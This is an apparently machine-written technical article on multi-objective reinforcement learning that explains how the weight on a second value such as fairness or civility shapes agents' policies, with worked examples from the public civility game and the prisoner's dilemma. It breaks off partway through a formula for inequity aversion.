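# Reinforcement learning agents that trade material payoff against a second value: what the objective weights do

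## Background: two rewards, one agent, and the games used to test them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. Most work gives the program a single reward to maximise, but some researchers give it two. One is a material payoff, which is what the program earns for itself in the task or game. The other is a second value, such as fairness, the welfare of others, obedience to a norm, or a good reputation. A coefficient called the weight sets how much the second value counts. Researchers build such programs partly to model how people trade money against principle, and partly to keep machines within ethical bounds while they pursue a task. Someone has to choose the weight, but its effect is hard to foresee. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and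 colleagues (2021) give the example of an engineer who wants a power system to double its average output. Doubling the reward for output may not achieve this, because the relation between weights and outcomes need not be linear.

### States, actions and rewards

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of how the two interact. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, which gives either one action or a probability for each action in every state.

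The agent tries to maximise its expected discounted return, the expected value of the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … of present and future rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 1 now, 0.9 one step later and about 0.35 after ten steps. A reward of 0.5 at every step, for ever, gives a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.

Q-learning is a simple algorithm for finding a good policy without knowing the transition probabilities in advance. The agent keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a: its current estimate of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, which brings a reward r and a new state s′, it revises the entry:

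Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of bargaining agents, uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Suppose an entry is 2.0, the action brings a reward of 0.5, and the best entry in the next state is 3.0. The reward plus the discounted value of that best entry is 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 3.2, and the original entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 2.12.

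The agent usually takes the action with the highest entry, but 1 per cent of the time in that simulation it picks at random, because it might never discover a better option if it didn't explore. For a single agent in a finite environment, enough exploration and a suitably shrinking learning rate guarantee that the table converges to the true values. This guarantee no longer holds when a second agent is learning in the same environment, because the consequences of the first agent's actions change as the second one learns.

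### From one reward to two

In a multi-objective Markov decision process the reward is a vector, a list with one number for each objective. With two objectives, every step brings a pair of rewards and every policy has a pair of expected returns, V₁ for material payoff and V₂ for the second value. Two policies may then have no natural ranking, since one can be better on payoff and the other on the second value. The usual remedy is a weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation:

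(1 − ω) V₁ + ω V₂

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, is the second value's share of the combined objective. The agent optimizes only payoff at ω = 0 and only the second value at ω = 1.

Many papers instead fix the weight on payoff at 1 and write V₁ + w V₂. This is the same objective divided by 1 − ω, so w = ω / (1 − ω) and ω = w / (1 + w). Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the ranking of policies. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for ω correspond to ratio weights w of 0.25, 1 and 4. Raising ω from 0.8 to 0.9 raises w from 4 to 9, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only about 0.14 to w, so the same results can look abrupt when plotted against one weight and gradual when plotted against the other.

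A weight means little without the size of the reward it multiplies. An agent that earns a bonus of 0.2 for each fair outcome at w = 4 faces the same trade-off as one that earns 0.8 at w = 1. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) could express collisions, driver time and energy use in money, which gives equal weights a plain meaning. As Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) point out in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, moral objectives usually have no such common scale, and the combined reward then depends on arbitrary choices of unit.

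Designers also differ in when they combine the two rewards. They can add the weighted rewards first and then run ordinary Q-learning, since, as Pathare and colleagues note, each set of weights defines a problem with a single reward. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a separate Q-table for each objective and take the weighted sum of the tables when choosing an action. For a fixed policy, the two methods give the same values. During learning they can diverge, because the update to each separate table uses the next action that is best for that table's objective. Suppose the next state offers one action worth 5 in payoff and 1 in the second value, and another worth 3 and 4. At ω = 0.5 the combined values are 3 and 3.5, so the most the agent can get is 3.5. The separate tables are updated with 5 and 4, whose weighted sum is 4.5, which no single action delivers. A result from one method may therefore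 not hold for the other at the same weight.

What the weighted sum selects from is easiest to see with a few policies side by side. The values here are invented.

| Policy | Payoff | Second value | Sum at ω = 0.2 | Sum at ω = 0.5 | Sum at ω = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | **8.2** | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.8 | **6.5** | 6.2 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | **7.6** |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

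Policy B dominates D, meaning that it does better on both objectives, so nobody who values both has a reason to choose D. A, B and C make up the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no objective can improve without another getting worse. As ω rises, the best policy switches from A to B and then to C, each time at a threshold weight. Between thresholds, changing ω does not change the best policy. A weighted sum can also miss part of a front, because it selects only from the convex hull, the outcomes that are best for at least one choice of weights.

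### What the second value can be

Equal shares are the simplest case. Zhang and colleagues give both agents a fixed bonus whenever their payoffs are identical, even if both are zero, and no bonus otherwise. Inequity aversion, a graded alternative from behavioural economics, subtracts a penalty that grows with the gap between payoffs, often more steeply when the agent is behind (envy) than when it is ahead (guilt).

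An agent can instead be rewarded for another's payoff. Such an agent values a large gain for its partner even if the gap between their payoffs widens, whereas an inequity-averse agent may give up some of its own payoff to close the gap. With more than two agents, the designer must also decide how to combine the agents' payoffs. Ghasemi and Crowley mention using the sum or the payoff of the worst-off agent.

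Norm compliance attaches a reward or penalty to the act itself, such as a fine for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a design that separates the agent's individual and ethical rewards, then chooses weights under which every optimal policy is also the best available on the ethical objective. A designer could also write the norm as a hard constraint that no payoff can override. Ghasemi and Crowley criticize both approaches, arguing that fixed rules fail in ambiguous or changing situations, while a single combined reward hides the trade-off and encourages the agent to exploit the proxy for the moral goal.

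Reputation is a record of past conduct that others can see. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies its use among learning agents. Reputation counts as a second value only if it enters the reward. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), agents choose partners based on past actions, so defecting brings an immediate gain but may drive away future partners. Cooperating can therefore increase an agent's own payoff over a long enough horizon, even if its reward includes nothing else.

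### Three games

Most experiments on these agents use small games from economics. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The stag hunt has the same form. Cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes both players, and defecting means catching a hare alone. The table gives a player's own payoffs, using the customary figures for the prisoner's dilemma and one suitable set for the stag hunt.

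| Own move | Other's move | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 0 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 3 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

A best response is the policy that gives a player the highest reward, given what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best response to a cooperator (5 against 3) and also to a defector (1 against 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing policy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it gives each player 1, when mutual cooperation would have given each 3. Games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does, are called social dilemmas.

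The stag hunt removes the temptation to desert a cooperating partner, since a player gets 4 for hunting together and 3 for deserting. It has two equilibria in which neither player randomises, one where both hunt the stag and one where both catch hares, and the difficulty is trusting the other player to hunt the stag. With these payoffs, a player does better to cooperate only if the other is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) treats the stag hunt as a test of coordination and the prisoner's dilemma as a test of whether individual incentives defeat the common good. It also lists public-goods games, which extend the problem in the prisoner's dilemma to groups, and sequential social dilemmas, in which cooperating takes a series of actions over time rather than a single move.

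In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers a share p of a sum of money to the other, the responder. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − p; otherwise both get nothing. Simulations usually describe the responder by a threshold q, the smallest offer it will accept. Zhang and colleagues allow offers and thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8.

If both players want only money and the responder decides after seeing the offer, the responder gains by accepting any positive offer. A proposer who reasons this through offers the minimum. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) explains that the game also has other Nash equilibria. Whenever the offer exactly matches the lowest amount the responder will accept, neither player gains by changing strategy alone. For example, the proposer may offer half while the responder rejects anything less. An equal split between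 two learning agents therefore does not prove that a fairness reward produced it.

People usually offer more than the minimum. Zhang and colleagues report that typical offers are 40 to 50 per cent of the sum and that responders often reject offers below 20 per cent. *Know your neighbor*, a study of fairness in social settings, reports the same rejection point but a usual range of 25 to 50 per cent. In the meta-analyses that Schank and Miller summarise, the mean offer is 41.5 per cent, the mean threshold is 27.1 per cent, and responders reject 16 per cent of offers. Half is the most common offer, and fewer than 4 per cent of offers are a tenth of the sum or less.

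These figures are weaker evidence of fairness in proposers than they look. Schank and Miller report that the rejection rate falls roughly in a straight line as offers rise, from very high for the lowest offers to very low at one half. If the line runs from certain rejection at zero to certain acceptance at one half, an offer of a share p succeeds with probability 2p, and the proposer's expected earnings, 2p(1 − p), are highest at p = 0.5. A purely selfish proposer who knew this would split the money evenly. The rejections are harder to explain by self-interest, at least in a single anonymous round, because the responder gives up money and gets nothing material in return.

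### Kinds of evidence

Mathematics can establish which policy is best at every weight, provided the game is as stated and the agent finds that policy. Simulations test whether agents do find it. The experimenter writes the reward, so they can change ω alone and watch what the agents learn, but the worlds are tiny. The main model of Zhang and colleagues has nine states and three actions. Experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, are closer to practical use, but their rewards often come from imperfect graders, and some vary more than others. An objective's effective weight, meaning its actual influence on learning, can then differ from the number in the formula. Outsiders cannot vary the training weights of deployed chatbots and must rely on what developers publish. If a developer does not mention a weight, outsiders cannot tell whether there is one.

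## What a weight does to a single agent: theory

When one agent learns alone in a fixed environment, a designer who knows that environment can calculate every threshold weight in advance. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, work through a game small enough to check by hand.

### The public civility game

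Two agents walk from home to work each day. Garbage blocks the path of the learning agent, on the left. It can throw the garbage aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if that agent is standing where the garbage lands. It can also carry the garbage to a bin, which is safe but slow. The agent on the right follows a fixed routine, except that it has a 50 per cent chance of standing still at the start.

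The learning agent's payoff is 20 when it is at its destination and −1 otherwise. Its second value, civility, is −1 for hitting the other agent with garbage, +1 for using the bin, and 0 for anything else, including throwing the garbage where it hits nobody. Three policies are each best for some range of weights. The table gives their expected returns and weighted sums at three values of the ratio weight w, with the weight on payoff fixed at 1.

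| Policy | Payoff | Second value | Sum at w = 5 | Sum at w = 6 | Sum at w = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | **2.17** | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | 2.03 | **2.15** | 2.39 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.03 | **2.51** |

The unethical policy throws the garbage without regard for the other agent. The regimented policy obeys the rule against hitting but does not always use the bin, and the ethical policy always uses the bin. The discount factor is 0.7, so a reward of 1 after four steps is worth 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24, which matches the ethical policy's score. The regimented policy scores half that, as it would if it used the bin only when the other agent was in the way.

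The thresholds are the weights at which two neighbouring policies tie:

4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, so w = 3.24 / 0.62 ≈ 5.2

1.43 + 0.12w = 0.59 + 0.24w, so w = 0.84 / 0.12 = 7

Raising w from 0 to 5 leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent stops hitting people just above w = 5.2 and always uses the bin just above w = 7, after which further increases have no effect. As shares of the combined objective, the two thresholds are ω ≈ 0.84 and ω = 0.875. A designer who tried ω in steps of 0.1 from 0.1 to 0.9 would see the unethical policy at 0.8 and the ethical one at 0.9, and would miss the regimented policy between them.

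At a weight of exactly 7, the ethical and regimented policies tie, so the designer needs a slightly larger weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues chose 7.1, and an agent using Q-learning learned the ethical policy. But at 7.1 the ethical policy scores only 0.012 more than the regimented one (2.294 versus 2.282). In a larger problem, where an agent's estimates are rougher, errors could easily hide a gap that small.

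### The convex hull and the smallest sufficient weight

Each policy's weighted sum, plotted against w, is a straight line that starts at the policy's payoff and has the policy's second value as its slope. The best policy at any given w is the one whose line is highest there. The policies whose lines are highest at some w make up the convex hull, and the thresholds are the values of w where the highest line changes. As w grows, each new highest line is steeper than the last, so the best attainable sum is a convex function of w. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that the optimal value is convex in the weights for any number of objectives.

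Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use the hull to solve what they call the ethical embedding problem, which is to find a weight at which every optimal policy is ethical. They count a policy as ethical only if it never breaks a norm and collects as much reward for praiseworthy acts as any policy could. Among ethical policies, the agent should choose the one with the highest payoff.

Their algorithm begins by computing the hull with an existing method, Convex Hull Value Iteration. It then picks out the policy on the hull with the highest second value, whose returns are V₁* and V₂*, and the runner-up on the second value, with returns V₁′ and V₂′. The weight must satisfy

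w > (V₁′ − V₁*) / (V₂* − V₂′)

In the civility game, this weight is (1.43 − 0.59) / (0.24 − 0.12) = 7. The algorithm can ignore the rest of the hull because its lines become the highest in order of steepness as the weight increases, so the steepest line passes the next steepest last. The ethical policy passes the unethical one at about 5.5, before it passes the regimented one. Any weight above 7 would also work, but the researchers look for the smallest so that the new learning problem stays as close as possible to the original.

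The guarantee holds only if an ethical policy exists. The second value weights the reward for praiseworthy acts and the penalty for breaking norms equally, so if two good deeds worth +1 each required one violation worth −1, the deeds would outweigh the violation. The designer also needs a model of the environment good enough to compute the hull.

The problem must also be finite. Suppose an agent could bend a norm to any degree ε between 0 and 1, gaining ε in payoff and losing ε² in the second value. The net gain, ε − wε², is highest at ε = 1/(2w) for any w above one half, so raising the weight shrinks the violation but never eliminates it. With finitely many states and actions, the search need only cover the finitely many deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state. There is then a highest threshold, which a finite weight can exceed.

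### Why a higher weight never lowers the second value

In the civility game the second value of the best policy climbs from −0.5 to 0.12 to 0.24 as the weight rises. It can never fall, in this game or any other that stays fixed while the agent learns. Let π be a best policy at weight w, and π′ a best policy at a larger weight w′. Each does at least as well as the other at its own weight:

V₁(π) + w V₂(π) ≥ V₁(π′) + w V₂(π′)

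V₁(π′) + w′ V₂(π′) ≥ V₁(π) + w′ V₂(π)

Adding the two and cancelling the payoffs gives (w′ − w)(V₂(π′) − V₂(π)) ≥ 0

Since w′ − w is positive, V₂(π′) is at least as large as V₂(π). Substituting this into the first line shows that payoff never rises, as long as w is not negative. The proof does not require the problem to be finite or the front to have a particular shape.

The proof assumes that the agent finds a best policy at both weights. An agent that stops learning early or settles on a mediocre policy can score worse on the second value after that value's weight goes up. The proof also assumes that nothing else responds to the change, so the result can fail when other agents adapt.

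The result applies to the second value as a whole. If that value is a sum, such as norm-keeping plus good deeds, one part can fall while the total rises. With three or more objectives, raising one weight and holding the others fixed never lowers the objective whose weight went up and never raises the weighted total of the others. Any single one of the others may still rise or fall.

### Rescaling a reward

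Since only the product of weight and reward matters, multiplying every reward for the second value by c has the same effect as changing its weight from w to cw. If the civility game gave a reward of 10 for using the bin and −10 for hitting someone, the thresholds would fall to about 0.52 and 0.7, and the agent would behave as before at a tenth of the weight. Multiplying the material payoff by 10 instead would raise the thresholds to about 52 and 70.

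Some standard tests of single-reward learning have weights built into the reward. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of Hopper, a simulated robot whose reward is 1.5 times its forward speed, plus 0.001 times a control-cost term, plus a bonus for not falling. The importance of each term depends on how much it varies from one policy to another as well as on its coefficient, so speed is not 1,500 times as important as control cost just because its coefficient is 1,500 times as large.

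### Outcomes that no weight selects

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon describe a delivery company with two large clients, A and B, that wants to make many deliveries without neglecting either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its truck can make ten deliveries a day to A, ten to B, or four to each, because driving between the two takes time. Splitting the day is on the Pareto front, since neither alternative is better for both clients, but no weight selects it. If the weight on B is ω and the weight on A is 1 − ω, serving only A scores 10(1 − ω), serving only B scores 10ω, and splitting the day always scores 4. The higher of the first two scores is always at least 5.

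The split lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line between the two extremes. A company that may randomise can fill the dent by tossing a coin each morning to choose which client to serve all day. Each client then receives five deliveries on average instead of four. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) shows more generally that once policies may randomise, the set of attainable average outcomes has no dents, and every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some choice of weights.

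This is of limited help because the coin toss is optimal only at ω = 0.5, where serving only A, serving only B and every mixture of the two also score 5. The weight therefore does not single out the even mixture, and the slightest change in ω makes serving only A or only B best. Deschamps and colleagues add that randomising can be ethically questionable where people need strong guarantees, as in medical treatment.

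### Constraints that set their own weight

A designer can avoid choosing a weight by stating a limit instead: maximise payoff, provided that the average number of violations per episode is no more than d. An episode is one complete run of the task. The usual way to train an agent under such a limit is to subtract λ from its reward for each violation and adjust λ as training proceeds. This λ is a Lagrange multiplier, and it does the same job as a ratio weight. Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, use the update

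λ ← λ + η (Ĉ − d)

where Ĉ is the recent average number of violations and η is a step size. They also keep λ between zero and a fixed maximum. With a limit of 1, a recent average of 3 and a step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.2. When the agent does better than the limit requires, λ falls again.

A limit such as one violation per episode is easy to interpret, unlike a weight of 7. A limit also avoids much of the trouble with units. If the designer doubles all the payoffs, the λ that enforces the limit doubles too, and the agent ends up with the same policy.

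Suppose that in the civility game the designer requires the second value to average at least zero. The regimented policy exceeds this requirement, so an agent that may randomise can earn a higher payoff by following the unethical policy about 19 per cent of the time and the regimented one otherwise. This lowers the average second value to exactly zero and raises the payoff from 1.43, under the regimented policy alone, to about 2.06. The multiplier must then be 5.2, the threshold at which the two policies tie, because at any other multiplier the agent would strictly prefer one of them.

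A weakness of the limit in this example is that it applies only to the average, so the agent still hits people in some runs and makes up for it by using the bin in others. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that under a constraint the best policy may have to randomise, and that which policy is best can depend on where the agent starts. With a single reward, by contrast, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state.

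### Strict priority

A designer who wants no exchange rate between payoff and the second value can use a strict priority ordering, also known as a lexicographic ordering. The agent then compares policies on the second value first and uses payoff only to break ties. In the civility game, it would choose the ethical policy even if the unethical one had a payoff of a million.

No single reward can reproduce this ordering in every environment. Suppose two safe outcomes are worth 10 and 0, and a disaster is worth −1,000,000. Under strict priority, the agent won't give up a certain 0 for a gamble between the 10 and the disaster, however small the risk. An agent maximising expected value takes that gamble whenever the chance of disaster is below about 1 in 100,000. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

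Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to continuity, one axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. An infinitely bad outcome violates this axiom. If an agent's preferences satisfy the theory's other axioms but not continuity, they can be expressed as a list of numbers that the agent compares in order. With a single unsafe outcome, the list needs only two numbers, the probability of staying safe and the expected reward if the agent stays safe.

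This is consistent with the ethical embedding result, in which an ordinary weight produced strict priority, because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues compute their weight for one finite environment, where the agent cannot trade away arbitrarily small amounts of the second value. If no gamble on offer carried a risk below 1 in 1,000, the penalty of 1,000,000 would be more than enough. The same weight might fail in a world with finer gradations of risk. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, found that a weighted sum and a priority ordering with a threshold produced the same optimal policy in a version of Pac-Man.

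Strict priority never forces the agent to randomise, as a constraint can. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite problem with discounting, some deterministic policy is best from every starting state. They also compare the methods on a path-planning problem in which the shortest route crosses an unsafe region. With a penalty, or with a limit above zero, the agent cuts through part of the region to save distance, while under strict priority it goes all the way round.

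The drawback of this approach is that the agent will accept any loss on the second objective for a tiny gain on the first. If every action carries a slightly different risk, the agent chooses by risk alone, regardless of payoff. Designers can soften the rule by treating all scores above some threshold as equal, but they then have to choose the threshold.

A priority ordering can include several moral values. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2026) extend ethical embedding to this case. They illustrate it with an autonomous vehicle that must balance safety, comfort and its own goal, which they call achievement. The vehicle's behaviour depends on how the designer ranks the three.

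Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that such a ranking is the same in every situation. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other circumstances the promise might matter more than the other person's welfare. They also object to treating achievement as a moral value, because an agent that ranks it above any genuine moral value will sometimes put its own goal before morality. This second objection does not apply to the 2022 civility game, in which payoff always ranks last.

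### Judging the average or each episode

The delivery company cares about whichever client does worse. It could score an outcome by the smaller of the two delivery counts, which is a non-linear utility: no weighted sum of the counts gives the same ranking. With a utility of this kind, it matters whether the company averages before or after applying it. Let G be the list of returns from one episode, u the utility, and E the average over episodes. The two criteria are

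Scalarised expected returns (SER): u(E[G])

Expected scalarised returns (ESR): E[u(G)]

Under SER, the company averages each client's deliveries over many days and then takes the smaller average. Under ESR, it takes the smaller count each day and then averages those daily minimums.

| Policy | Average deliveries to A and B | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin, serve one client all day | 5 and 5 | **5** | 0 |
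| Split the day | 4 and 4 | 4 | **4** |

The coin toss scores higher under SER, but splitting the day scores higher under ESR because the coin toss leaves one client with nothing every day. The right criterion depends on whether a client who gets nothing today will accept a double load tomorrow. With a weighted sum, the two criteria give the same ranking, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages.

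Harm often cannot be made up in this way, and Singh and colleagues argue that ethical violations should therefore count episode by episode. They define a utility that gives credit for payoff only while an episode stays within a budget of violations:

u = σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) × payoff − v

Here v is the number of violations, k is the budget, and σ is a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1 as its argument goes from strongly negative to strongly positive. With a budget of one violation and a payoff of 20, an episode with one violation scores about 18.95 and an episode with two scores about −1.95.

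Two agents both earn 20 in every episode and average one violation per episode. The first commits one violation in every episode. The second commits none in nine episodes out of ten and ten in the remaining one. SER gives both agents 18.95 because their averages are identical, while ESR gives the first 18.95 and the second 17. A weighted sum of payoff and violations also gives both agents the same score, whatever the weight.

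An agent optimising for ESR must keep track of the returns it has accumulated so far. An agent with one violation left in its budget should act differently from one that has used up its budget, even if their surroundings look the same. The truck's choices must likewise depend on which client it has already served.

### Values that carry no weight

All of these methods assume that the designer has listed everything that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies what happens when the list is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world, but the agent's reward covers only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature means less of another. They prove that if the reward always increases with the features it covers, and the agent's optimisation converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible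 level. If any of an omitted feature were left, the agent could convert it into something that earns reward.

Suppose 12 units of a resource are divided among payoff, fairness and safety, and the person's true utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. An even division gives each 4 units, for a utility of 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. An agent rewarded only for payoff and fairness, with equal weights, moves safety's 4 units to the other two, leaving 6, 6 and 0. Its own score rises from 4 to about 4.9, but the person's utility falls from 6 to about 4.9. Changing the weights would only shift resources between payoff and fairness, and safety would stay at zero. In this example the loss is limited because safety cannot go below zero. In the general model, if the omitted feature can fall low enough, the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

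The theorem depends on the features competing for the same resources. If fairness required safety, an agent rewarded for fairness would also preserve some safety. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies within the model: limiting how much the agent may change the world, and letting people correct its objective as it acts, provided it acts slowly enough for the corrections to take effect. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates this work to an older problem in economics, in which paying employees for measurable results draws their effort away from work that isn't measured.

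### Whether one reward is enough

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton proposed that maximising reward could account for intelligence in general, natural and artificial. They meant a scalar reward, a single number at each step, and claimed it can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They saw methods for several objectives as solutions to special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that the scalar case is the special one, since a single reward is a list of length one. They cite the dents that no weighting can reach and the priority orderings that no scalar can represent. They also argue that an agent which learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when people change their priorities, and can explain which trade-off led to a bad decision, whereas an agent that has only seen the total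 would have to learn again. They add that evolution may select for reproduction alone, but the animals it produces respond to hunger, thirst, pain and company as separate drives. They accept that a scalar reward is enough for some abilities, including imitation and acquiring knowledge.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) concedes that having many drives does not by itself rule out a scalar reward. A fixed formula can combine the drives, and if their importance varies with circumstances, the designer can include those circumstances in the state. Constraints are harder to capture, because a goal such as gathering food within a risk budget may have only a randomised optimum, such as foraging half the time, whereas a scalar reward always has at least one deterministic optimum. The same difficulty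 arose in the civility game, where a weight of 5.2 made the required mixture one of many equally good policies but could not make it the only best one.

*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues against the scalar view using experiments. The experimenters trained some agents on a fixed scalar reward and others on several objectives. They then scored the multi-objective solutions with the same scalar reward in altered environments and recorded the best score in each. This shows the value of having a range of policies to choose from, but it favors the multi-objective method by choosing the policy after seeing the scores, when in use someone would have to choose it beforehand.

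Whether a scalar reward is enough also depends on what the agent can observe. Singh and colleagues trained their agents on a per-episode budget using a standard single-reward algorithm. They added the running totals of payoff and penalties to the agents' observations and rewarded them at each step with the change in utility since the previous step. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole episode. If an agent can see how much of its budget it has used, a single reward can therefore express a limit that no weighted sum of payoff and violations can.

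## Two agents with different weights: theory

The single-agent results assume that nothing else in the environment adapts to the agent's policy. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) rewards an agent for what happens to others, but keeps this assumption by giving the others fixed policies. It multiplies the agent's own reward by one "caring" coefficient and the other agents' expected return by another, so the agent can range from selfish to selfless. A caring agent might return a shared tool so that others can use it, but the others never learn to exploit this. If both agents learn, each one's best policy depends on the other's policy, and so indirectly on the other's weight.

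### Caring about the other player's payoff

The prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 as before, is small enough that we can work out every case. If an agent's second value is the other player's payoff, with weight ω, the agent scores the four outcomes as follows.

| Own move | Other's move | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3(1 − ω) + 3ω = 3 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5(1 − ω) |
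| Cooperate | Defect | 5ω |
| Defect | Defect | (1 − ω) + ω = 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 3 > 5(1 − ω), which means ω > 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is better if 5ω > 1, which means ω > 0.2. An agent with a weight below 0.2 therefore always defects, and one with a weight above 0.4 always cooperates. An agent with a weight between 0.2 and 0.4 defects against a cooperator and cooperates with a defector.

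A mildly altruistic agent cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators because helping a defector takes less from the agent and gives more to the other player. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers its own by 2 and raises the other's by 3. This second value doesn't reward the agent for returning favours or punishing defection.

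The next table lists the equilibria in which neither agent randomises, using weights of 0, 0.3 and 0.5 to represent the three ranges.

| Agent A's ω | Agent B's ω | Moves of A and B | Payoffs of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Defect, defect | 1, 1 |
| 0.3 | 0 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Cooperate, defect *or* defect, cooperate | 0, 5 *or* 5, 0 |
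| 0.5 | 0.3 | Cooperate, defect | 0, 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 |

An agent with a weight of ω = 0.5 cooperates with a selfish opponent and gets 0, although it could have had 1 by defecting. Cooperating is still the better choice by its own objective, which counts both payoffs equally. It raises their total from 2 to 5, and so raises the agent's weighted sum from 1 to 2.5. A designer who looked only at the weighted sum would not see that the agent was being exploited.

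Raising one agent's weight can also change which agent receives the total payoff without changing the total. Suppose B has a weight of 0.3. If A is selfish, B cooperates and A gets 5. If A's weight rises to 0.5, A cooperates, and B switches to defecting and gets 5. The agents cooperate with each other only if both weights are above 0.4.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal outcomes either. Two agents with weights of 0.3 have the same objective in the same game, but one ends with 5 and the other with 0. Chance events early in learning may decide which agent gets 5. There is also an equilibrium in which both randomise. An agent with weight ω is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when the other cooperates with probability 5ω − 1, so at ω = 0.3 each cooperates half the time and earns 2.25 on average. This equilibrium is unstable because if one agent cooperates slightly less than half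 the time, the other's best response is always to cooperate, and the first then does best by always defecting.

With unequal middling weights, the less altruistic agent cooperates more often in the randomised equilibrium, contrary to the usual expectation. If A has a weight of 0.25 and B has a weight of 0.35, B must cooperate with probability 0.25 to keep A indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and A must cooperate with probability 0.75 to keep B indifferent. A therefore cooperates three times as often as B. A earns about 1.06 on average, and B earns about 3.56.

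These thresholds depend on how the designer defines the second value. If it is the total payoff of both players instead of the other's payoff alone, the weighted sum becomes the agent's own payoff plus ω times the other's, because the agent's own payoff counts in both terms. The thresholds then rise from 0.2 and 0.4 to 0.25 and about 0.67. An agent with a weight of 0.5 always cooperates if the second value is the other's payoff alone, but defects against cooperators if it is the total.

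### Inequity aversion

Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, proposed what has become the standard formula for inequity aversion. With two players, a player who earns x when the other earns y has the utility

U = x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0)

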